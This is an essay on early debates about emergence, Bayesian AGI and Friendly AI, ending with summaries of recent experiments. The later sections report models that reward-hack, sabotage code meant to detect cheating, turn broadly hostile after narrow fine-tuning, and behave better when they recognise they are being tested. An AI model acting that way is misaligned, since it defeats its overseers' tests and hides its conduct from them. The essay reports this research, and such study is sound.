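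Yudkowsky's next reply survives in part because Loosemore quoted it on 8 September. In it, Yudkowsky reversed the astronomy analogy. He wrote that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. He then supposed that planets really moved in ellipses, but that ellipses took too much computation, so astronomers had to approximate them with epicycles. The astronomers would still need to know about the ellipses to find good approximations. In this analogy, Bayesian theory corresponds to the ellipses, and whatever a real machine is able to compute corresponds to the epicycles.

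He had also narrowed his challenge and now wanted a solid predictive equation about cognitive systems, where earlier he had been willing to accept a useful result about anything. Loosemore said this showed he had missed the argument, which was "at the paradigm level". Loosemore was not claiming that a Bayesian reasoner with an infinitely large computer would fail in some situation, or that somebody at the Santa Fe Institute, the best-known centre for research on complex systems, had a better equation. He compared answering the challenge to Copernicus getting drawn into an argument about the exact orbit of Mercury.

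To support the comparison, Loosemore quoted an astronomy textbook by John D. Fix. According to Fix, Ptolemy's followers could explain every observation that Copernicus could, and Copernicus's system, with its epicycles, had at least as many circles as theirs. Copernicus argued from simplicity and elegance, and Loosemore said he was doing the same. He argued that in every adaptive system that complexity researchers had studied, the behaviour of the whole differed greatly from the mechanisms of the parts. A Bayesian machine built from Bayesian parts would therefore be a "freak", and he said that believing in such freaks would go against Occam's razor.

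The history supports Yudkowsky at least as well. Copernicus published his theory in 1543. Johannes Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses in 1609 and issued tables of planetary positions in 1627, and in 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the Sun as Kepler had predicted. An astronomer who rejected the theory in 1543 because it did not give better predictions was wrong about the planets, but he was asking for the right thing, since better predictions later did much to settle the matter.

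The appeal to Occam's razor also depends on which systems one counts. People who study complex systems collect cases in which the whole surprises anyone who knows the parts, but many systems don't surprise anyone in this way. A proof made up of valid steps is itself valid, however many steps it has. The central question was whether a learning machine could be like a proof in this respect, and it could not be answered with examples from ecology or the Game of Life.

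Loosemore demanded a demonstration of a complete Bayesian system that gathered its own knowledge from a non-trivial environment and formed new, increasingly abstract concepts in domains far from its original programming. He would not accept proofs about the system's Bayesian core, because he expected the trouble to come from the parts that connect the core to the world. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, one of the main authorities on Bayesian theory, had written about an imaginary robot that reasoned perfectly, and Yudkowsky recalled snorting when he saw that the robot's hypotheses were already formulated for it.

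Loosemore also required that the system contain no code that might make it complex, but he had no fixed list of the features that make a system complex. If someone had shown him a Bayesian program that learned its own concepts, he could have rejected it by saying that a complex mechanism was hidden in it.

A later program did some of what he asked. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, described a Bayesian system that learned a new handwritten character from a single example. When picking out another copy of the character, it had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. But its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, and it learned only characters. Its success in one such domain does not refute a prediction that problems will arise in broader ones.

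In a postscript to *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), a compilation of his messages, Loosemore conceded that a full Bayesian AGI might turn out not to be complex, which he said would be extraordinarily interesting. This made his position more reasonable, because one working machine could refute it. Evidence in its favour was harder to find, and he later admitted that clear evidence might never appear, since researchers could always blame a stalled project on not having done enough work. He also pointed out that he would have expected AI's fifty years of disappointment. But anyone who thought computers were too slow would have expected the same, so the disappointments did little to show which explanation was right.

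### Wilson's summary

By 20 September, Michael Wilson, who sided with the Singularity Institute, thought the argument had gone on too long to be worth continuing. In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) set out in twelve points his own position and, to a lesser extent, the institute's, as he understood them. He was replying to Goertzel, who had suggested a milder definition of unpredictable emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole is predictable in principle from the parts but the calculation is too hard to carry out.

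Much of Wilson's message concerns Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself. Loosemore had argued that if working AGIs are complex, an absolute guarantee of friendliness is impossible. Wilson answered that the institute needed only to show that the machine's goals would stay within certain bounds, not to predict what it would think or do. Similarly, someone who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still be sure that it will be legal.

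Wilson thought that this kind of guarantee required a machine to be "Bayesian from the ground up". He argued that rational components joined by a rational framework make a rational whole, much like the steps of a proof. Yudkowsky had defended Bayesian theory as a measure of intelligence and not a design, but Wilson proposed using it as the design, so Loosemore's objection does apply to his proposal. Wilson admitted that the theoretical work so far had assumed unlimited computing power. He was looking for a design that an actual computer could run, knew of nobody else who was, and was still working on a demonstration.

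He thought it entirely possible that somebody would reach AGI through emergence instead, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but that this would be a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. In October, in a thread about experiments that Loosemore had proposed, Wilson also argued that a formally verifiable AGI would make better use of existing hardware, since engineers design computers to run formal software and not to simulate organisms.

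Wilson said that complexity theory had produced "a vast amount of hype, a small amount of interesting maths" and very few theories that made useful predictions in other subjects. He noted that nobody had answered Yudkowsky's challenge with a real example. He added that his opinion came from reading the science press and that evidence would easily change it. His account of the thread was fair, but it was a weak basis for judging a whole field, and nobody on his own side had yet answered Loosemore with a working machine.

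### The same test for "emergence" and "intelligence"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2007 with *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on Overcoming Bias. He objected to people saying that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon and treating this as an explanation. He did not object to the statement that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, because general relativity specifies exactly how. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" to see whether anything changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and a reader would expect the same observations from either sentence. Replacing "emergent" with "magical" does not change those expectations either.

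About ten years later, DragonGod argued in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* that claims of emergence are falsifiable. DragonGod defined a property of a system as emergent if none of the system's components has it to any degree. Someone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain therefore predicts that individual neurons are not conscious at all, and finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim. DragonGod compared "emergent" to "recursive". Someone who learns that the sorting method quicksort is recursive still cannot write it, but can rule out every method that isn't recursive.

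A commenter objected that by this definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain, and running Microsoft Windows is an emergent property of a computer. The definition adds little to the observation that brains are conscious and neurons are not. Another reader proposed calling a property emergent only if it makes no sense to ask whether the parts have it, but largely withdrew the proposal after the commenter pointed out that one can ask whether a neuron is conscious. Nobody knows how to test a neuron for consciousness, which further weakens the main example.

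The commenter also suggested a better test of whether emergence is a real subject. If researchers at the Santa Fe Institute often found unexpected uses for one another's work in apparently unrelated fields, that would be some evidence of a common theory. The same test would also have been a good one for Loosemore's claim that the same regularities appear in very different systems.

Loosemore's use of "emergent" is harder to dismiss than the one Yudkowsky attacked. When Loosemore called a regularity emergent, he meant that nobody could derive it mathematically from the rules governing a system's parts. A derivation would prove him wrong, so the claim is falsifiable. But it does not predict what the regularity will be, so it cannot help anyone choose between designs.

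Readers were still debating whether Yudkowsky had attacked a straw man 18 years after his essay, when the blog post *Emergence Spirals* proposed another definition of emergence. One reader searched the web for "the power of emergence" and quickly found respectable writers who seemed to credit emergence itself with powers. Another replied that searching for almost any phrase will turn up weak statements, and that Yudkowsky should have addressed the idea's leading defenders. Both readers had to guess whom he meant because the essay gives no examples of the people it criticizes.

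XiXiDu's *The Futility of Intelligence* applied the test to Yudkowsky's own subject by rewriting his essay with "intelligence" in place of "emergence". In one example, an AI takes over the world by using "its superhuman intelligence" to invent nanotechnology. Without the mention of intelligence, the AI takes over the world by inventing nanotechnology. The prediction is the same, and neither version gives any idea of how the AI would do it.

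A reader replied that an explanation can be real without going down to the level of muscles or neurons. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, because it might have won by having a head start or by cheating. Likewise, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" excludes luck, superior numbers and better weapons.

This answer is partly right, but a cheetah's speed can be measured with a stopwatch before the race. Another reader asked how anyone would tell an intelligent general from a lucky one. A general of ordinary skill has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four even battles in a row. If intelligent generals always win, and half of all generals are intelligent, four victories make it 94% likely that this one is. If only 1 general in 100 is intelligent, the figure is 14%. Calling a general intelligent therefore explains a victory only if there is a separate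 way to find out how common intelligence is among generals and who has it.

The two readers also disagreed about how far the trait extends. Dogs and small children make terrible generals, whatever training they get. The defender of "intelligence" expected the advantage to keep growing above the human range as it does below it. His critic suspected that it levels off, and that mastering a subject matters more than general cleverness. These views predict different things about machines, so the word passes Yudkowsky's test when the speaker says what the extra intelligence will achieve, but "The AI will win because it is more intelligent" fails if the only evidence of its intelligence is that it wins.

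### Trained networks and scaling laws

Neither side could cite an existing machine as an example in 2005. The neural networks that now write prose and computer programs are closer to Loosemore's picture than to Wilson's. A network has a very large number of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or arithmetic, and the local operations do not resemble either. In trying to define emergence, the philosopher David Chalmers had put such networks in the same class as the Game of Life, because both produce interesting behaviour by combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. The behaviour of a program in the business language COBOL comes instead from the complicated structure that a programmer gave it.

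Yudkowsky's comparison with lift has also held up. Language models learn by predicting the next word or word fragment, and their designers measure the error, or loss, with the logarithmic score that he recommended in 2005. The score works for these models even though nobody designed their parts to reason in a Bayesian way.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of different sizes, on different amounts of text and with different amounts of computation. They found that the loss fell as a power of each quantity, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for computation was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference within a wide range.

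This result partly supports both men. Researchers found a regularity of the whole system by experiment, without deriving it from the rules of the units, as Loosemore said they would have to. He had made this argument in a 2007 paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, where he urged AI researchers to build many systems and observe how local mechanisms relate to overall performance. But the regularity is also an equation that predicts specific outcomes better than chance, and Loosemore had treated the demand for such an equation as a misunderstanding. Machine-learning researchers got the equation by fitting curves to training runs, not from complexity theory.

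Scaling laws are falsifiable, and one has already needed correction. The law published by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the network about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by using it to design a new model, Chinchilla. It was a quarter of the size of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on over four times as much text with the same amount of computation. As predicted, Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

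The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss in advance, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. They also registered forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, and these were mostly close. Such forecasts are a much better test than Loosemore's appeal to fifty years of disappointment, because they could have turned out wrong.

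A falling loss does not show what a model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly succeeded. The change could not be predicted from the small models' performance. This is another sense of "emergence", which compares small networks with large ones rather than a network with its units.

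Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, it succeeds on 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per digit it succeeds on 11%, and at 95% on 60%. The success rate can therefore jump even though accuracy per digit may be rising smoothly. With a score that gave partial credit, several of the abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly improved gradually.

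This explains much of the mystery, but prediction is still difficult. Someone who wants correct sums needs the entire answer to be right, and can predict when the model will manage that only by knowing in advance which smoother quantity to track. OpenAI's report gives an example of a trend that misled people. On a task of judging whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out, several models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

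These results count against both men's positions on design. Loosemore warned that a design that works on a small scale would fail when scaled up, but networks of one basic design have kept improving through enormous increases in size. His warning was about machines with Bayesian parts, so this does not refute it, but it weakens the general rule he drew from complex systems. Yudkowsky had renounced "blind exploration" and resolved to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. Developers built the most capable systems without that understanding, by a route much closer to the brute force that Wilson had described and feared. The scaling laws do not make up for this lack of understanding where Wilson most wanted predictability, because they can accurately predict a model's loss but not its goals.

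## Calls for experiments on Friendly AI, 2002 to 2012

Goertzel thought people would learn to give machines good goals as they had learned most other things, by building simple versions and studying them. Loosemore agreed, and in October 2005, a few weeks after his dispute with Yudkowsky over complexity, he described the experiments he wanted. Wilson and Yudkowsky thought such experiments were dangerous, and that good results from a weak machine would reveal little about a strong one. If they were right, a claim that some design is safe would be very hard to test in time.

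Goertzel had favoured experiments for years before he described his plan in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). Developers would first build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' ethics and thinking, and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would then decide, knowing far more than it did in 2010, whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

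Goertzel doubted that a proof could replace the experiments. A proof about a program applies to a physical computer only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists have revised their theories before. A proof would also require turning "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He thought that people mostly understand their values through empathy and experience, which they cannot easily write down. He considered his own GOLEM design a possible path to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

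### Loosemore's virtual worlds

In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) assumed that a seed AI would have a motivational system underneath its intelligence, which determined what the intelligence felt compelled to do. The default motivation would be curiosity, without which the machine "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

By October Loosemore had a research programme. He wanted software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer assemble 100 designs for a cognitive system, feed them the same data, compare how they worked and behaved, and move on to another 100 the following week. He would then give small-scale minds different motivational systems and let them interact in simple virtual worlds. Researchers could observe whether the minds were stable, whether they cooperated and how they reacted to threats, look for early signs of breakdown, and perhaps track the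 systems' "thoughts". Loosemore suspected that motivation would be separate from intellect, as he believed it was in humans, which would let a designer change a machine's motivations without rebuilding the way it thought.

Wilson, whose replies quote much of the proposal, denied that the approach was new. John Holland's classifier systems and several later projects had also been built from many small interacting mechanisms. Loosemore answered that nobody had systematically varied the mechanisms of complete AGI systems in search of stability, which was true because no complete AGI system existed.

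Wilson also thought 100 designs a week was unrealistic, because people can invent and enter only so much detail in that time. The designs would have to be very simple or very similar. If intelligence came in modules, researchers could try many ways of connecting them, but someone would first have to build the modules, which would be the hard part.

Some arithmetic supports Loosemore. A design that involves only 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million possible versions, and trying them all at 100 a week would take about 200 years. Experimenters normally avoid this by varying several factors at once and estimating the effect of each, which might take a few hundred designs. But this shortcut works best when the choices have largely separate effects, and Loosemore's main thesis was that in a complex system they do not.

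Loosemore dismissed the institute's work on Friendly AI as "armchair speculation". Wilson replied that developing formal theories requires years of work on less complete ones, and that Loosemore would presumably dismiss theoretical physics too. But experiments have often confirmed physicists' predictions, so the comparison supports Friendly AI theory only if the theory eventually makes predictions that someone can check.

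Wilson thought the experiments on motivation were reasonable in themselves and similar to what Goertzel had long wanted. But he called them "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic", because he thought it was dangerous both to do the work and to generalise from it. He did not believe that anyone could find a stable, friendly motivational system by trial and error.

### Why repeated trials may not be enough

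Engineers learn a great deal from failures. If a bridge sways, they find out why and make the next one stiffer. Designers of an AI more capable than themselves may not get a second attempt, because a serious failure could end their ability to correct the AI. They can test weaker systems repeatedly, but those systems may behave well only because they are weak.

Yudkowsky gave a statistical version of this objection in an October 2013 discussion, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said he would trust 1,000 trials to predict the next one if they were all independent draws from the same barrel. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees 1,000 trials without a failure should put the chance that the next one fails at 1 in 1,002. But he said that 10,000 runs of a system in simulation and a later run in the real world are not draws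 from the same barrel.

Suppose 1 in 10 situations a finished system encounters is of a kind that nobody tested. The system fails in 0.1% of familiar situations, but its failure rate in the new ones could be anything from 0% to 100%. Its overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from just under 0.1% to just over 10%, and more trials in familiar situations would hardly narrow that range.

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent system, unlike its tested predecessors, to modify itself and to operate under conditions that had never varied before. Because it would modify itself, an error could permanently distort its purposes. He did not think statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in such a system. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, saw some role for testing alongside proofs and backup hardware, as in a mission to Mars, but thought testing would be less useful for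 superintelligence because the context would change so much.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, was less worried about sudden breakdowns. He thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked the last 10,000 times, without any check on its robustness, would not function well enough to be dangerous. His example of a robust system was the human brain, since no single part makes its decisions. Yudkowsky replied that brains do go wrong outside the environment in which they evolved, such as in one with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that people "don't go that haywire". Their shared example shows that a system can remain highly competent in a new environment while some of its old desires lead it astray.

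*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), a farewell post to the LessWrong community, recommends research on asteroid impacts as a model for AI safety. Scientists cannot rehearse a catastrophic impact, but they have tested much of what they need to know about one. Astronomers built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, others studied their composition with probes and meteorite samples, and engineers fired projectiles at high speed to study impacts. One commenter objected that nobody can run a controlled trial on universes with and without MIRI, and warned that people who insist on experiments may neglect important questions that are hard to test.

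The comparison with asteroids shows that an unrepeatable event can still have testable parts. Physicists have well-tested laws for scaling up the results of a small impact, but neither Loosemore nor his critics had any such laws for predicting a strong machine's goals from those of a weak one.

Safety claims are still testable despite this objection, because experimenters can change the context on purpose. They can train a harmless system in one setting, move it to another and see whether its goals carry over. Suppose such an experiment goes wrong 30% of the time if learned goals are fragile and 10% of the time if they are robust, and someone considers the two hypotheses equally likely. One bad result raises the probability of fragility from 50% to 75%. One good result lowers it only to 44%, but ten good results in a row, if they are independent, lower it to about 7%.

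Anyone who accepts the bad results as evidence must therefore accept the good ones too, though each good result may be much weaker evidence. The objection does limit which tests count. A thousand trials in one setting tell us less than a few in very different settings, and experimenters can gradually increase the difference between settings to see whether failures become more common. No small experiment can establish whether people could recover from a failure by a much stronger system.

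### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on learned goals

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to make AI safe through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. In 2001 he proposed that superintelligent machines be rewarded for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would also accept tiny pictures of smiley faces, and whether a sufficiently powerful AI would then fill the galaxy with them.

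In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, arguing that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not be too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. Yudkowsky said that many researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published a passage he could quote.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued by email in June 2006, and Hibbard's last long message, of 15 June, quotes much of the exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile, but said that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as the designer intended. He gave the example of an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs and learned to detect cloudy days instead. Any two photographs are different strings of ones and zeros, so telling them apart is trivial, but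 no photograph contains a label for the difference that matters.

He illustrated this with an imaginary AI whose training data consist of three human smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled as bad. Later the AI encounters two more human smiles and three smileys among other objects. Two rules fit all fifteen training examples perfectly, but one accepts only the human smiles and the other accepts the smileys as well.

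There are only 512 possible images of 3 by 3 black or white pixels, but there are about 10^154 rules for sorting them into two classes. If someone labels 100 of the images, about 10^124 of those rules still agree with every label. The learning program has to favor some of these rules over others, and that determines how it classifies the remaining 412 images.

Hibbard thought that human consensus would solve the problem. People rely on one another to classify things in roughly the same way, and nearly everyone agrees that a tiny smiley is not a human. In his view, an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. His 2004 paper had replaced fixed recognition with a two-layer system, in which human agreement teaches the AI what happiness is and the AI then learns behaviour that produces it. Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in this version, because the AI might count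 tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement.

Hibbard also objected that reinforcement learning was a general problem, not a particular algorithm. He regarded evolution and the scientific method as examples of it, and so argued that the failure of one primitive neural network proved nothing about other examples. He wanted a general proof, or at least an example that addressed the best version of his idea. In that version, the AI would recognise people as accurately as any human, keep relearning how to do so, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also assign the dead the lowest possible value, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people.

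Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. He thought the example illustrated a problem that arises whenever a designer trains a system without knowing which rule it has learned, and that more computing power would not solve it. He also complained that Hibbard could answer any criticism by appealing to some other, unspecified algorithm. By Popper's standard this was a good complaint, because if reinforcement learning includes every algorithm that might work, no failed algorithm can count against it.

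Yudkowsky was right that the training data don't determine the rule. Hibbard conceded part of this when he agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognise as accurately". But the smiley example shows only that a learner could choose the wrong rule, and a well-designed learner might reliably choose the right one. The army's tank experiment wouldn't settle this, and later attempts to trace it have found no reliable original account. Experiments were needed to find out how often learners choose the wrong rule, but neither man proposed one in 2006.

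### What SIAI could show for its work

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", the claim that an advanced AGI without a design for provable safety would very probably bring an involuntary end to humanity. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics.

Goertzel tried to reconstruct the argument himself. Its first two premises were that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and that human values are too fragile to survive a roughly accurate copy. The other two were that an AGI above a certain level would probably improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it, and that this would end badly unless the AGI had begun with a provably friendly design. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the claim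 about random minds reasonably plausible, but he considered human values fairly robust and expected progress towards a rapid takeoff to be gradual. He wrote that an argument that a disaster is possible is very different from an argument that it is likely.

SIAI helped to fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at SIAI. By 2010, people influenced by SIAI were commenting on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

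Muehlhauser largely accepted the complaint in a public dialogue with Goertzel in March 2012. He said that the "Scary Idea" was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He promised to write one for whatever parts of it he still believed after working through the details. Goertzel added that random minds were irrelevant because nobody proposed to build one. He said developers would choose goals that looked friendly and then raise the machine with care.

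The two also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could keep a goal as silly as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought the goal would drift towards something more sensible as the system interacted with the world. Muehlhauser thought the system would have reason to protect its goal, as the researcher Steve Omohundro had predicted. Goertzel admitted he had no rigorous argument, and pointed out that SIAI did not have one either. They could have studied what happens to odd goals in small learning systems, the kind of experiment Goertzel had recommended in his essay.

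Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) by asking whether SIAI had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who supported SIAI, said that he knew only some of its research and that he thought its main contribution had been to point out the problem. He also wanted tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved abnormally.

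Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He suggested that if SIAI had special insight into general intelligence, it should be able to make something profitable along the way, such as a better program for translation or speech recognition. This would bring in money and prestige, and test whether the insight was real. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of an AGI disaster in double digits, and that asking for commercial by-products was like demanding that the cure for a terminal disease have some other use.

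Tallinn explained why SIAI might reasonably not pursue profit, but he didn't offer another way to judge its work, whereas a patient can at least wait to see whether a cure works. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. If so, even an excellent theory of Friendly AI would be useless.

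*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) reviewed these questions at length and declined to recommend donations to the institute. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI with goals it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. In this scenario, the institute would be placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without an experiment to test it.

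Karnofsky's objection is close to the one Wilson had made to Loosemore, but Karnofsky directed it at theory. If the final trial allows no correction, an error in a proof is as dangerous as an error in an experiment. Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers have often published a proof that a system is secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security.

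Karnofsky also thought that SIAI avoided feedback on its own work. He saw few clear measures of success beyond designing a new website or publishing more papers, and no achievements impressive enough to support SIAI's apparent belief in its own superior rationality. He said that its case was too vague to refute conclusively. His own view was less open to the same charge because he listed endorsements and achievements that would change his mind.

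Karnofsky's alternative was to build AI as a tool. Google Maps calculates a route and displays it, but the user decides whether to drive. A tool-like AGI could recommend actions without carrying them out, so people could experiment with it safely. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument too vague and thought it didn't explain why software like Google Maps could not simply become more powerful.

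Tallinn had given a more practical answer in 2011, when he wrote that someone could turn such a system into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that carried out its suggestions. Developers have since built many AI agents in much the same way, using a fairly simple program to run the commands that a language model writes and feed the results back to it.

Muehlhauser read a draft of the review and replied that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He and Yudkowsky both published longer responses later that year. In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky still asked whether the institute's technical work would help anyone. Yudkowsky said that he had never had much hope of handing results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now", because developers would need to build with safety in mind from the start. His answer left few people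 who could ever show the theory to be useful.

### Experiments on trained models

Experimenters have since created the situation that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, a goal that fitted its training as well as reaching the coin did. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the error much less common.

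Hibbard's side of the argument has also held up fairly well. A current language model can easily explain the difference between a smiley and a human being, so it has learned a great deal about how people classify things. But knowing what people want does not guarantee that a model will act on it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, whereas the original model gave none.

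In a comparison run, the researchers used the same kind of flawed code but had the user request it for a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not give hostile answers to the open-ended questions. The effect of the training therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring out the effect, and the rate was lower on a broader set. In a later version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50%.

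MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to testing the change of context that worried Yudkowsky. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked for help with code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks on its own, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

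The team also found that if the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. This result favours Goertzel's approach, because researchers discovered both the problem and a partial solution by studying a system they could still control, and nobody had derived either from a theory of Friendly AI.

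Wilson and Yudkowsky mostly worried that a test would differ from reality in ways no one noticed. Current models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

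A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. In 26 evaluations unlike its training, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that they acted covertly less often when they believed this than when they did not.

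The test itself may therefore account for part of the improvement. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly 2% of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a rate of 0.4%, while users would experience a rate of up to 2%. More tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct the error. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues list the ability to distinguish tests from real use among the reasons why reliable safety testing has become harder.

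Researchers can respond by making tests more realistic, or by examining what happens inside the model, a modern version of Loosemore's plan to track his systems' thoughts. Anthropic (2025) reported in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that the model commented on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising tests made the model misbehave more often in some cases, though at rates roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's earlier models. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and a model may recognise a test in ways researchers have not identified.

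## Programs built or proposed as small examples of self-improvement

In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer who specialised in data compression, asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), however stupid. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney 2008), he reasoned that if RSI is possible, someone should be able to write a simple simulated world in which agents far below the human level improve themselves until they reach the limits of the simulation. He asked why anyone should believe that humans were on the threshold of RSI if no such model existed.

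The question was a good one because it could be answered without building a human-level machine. Mahoney ruled out genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and a fitness function written by someone else selects the survivors. He also ruled out simulations that give the agents outside information on how to improve, so both conditions exclude hidden help. If a programmer writes the fitness function, the agents can't improve beyond what it can measure, and Mahoney noted that nobody knew how to test for an IQ above 200.

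He also listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement. One argument against it was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. But checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A child with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but would need far longer to find those factors. Yampolskiy later gave the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself into one that can, the rewriting is part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve the problem after all. The proof is correct about what the program can do eventually, but it doesn't apply when time is limited.

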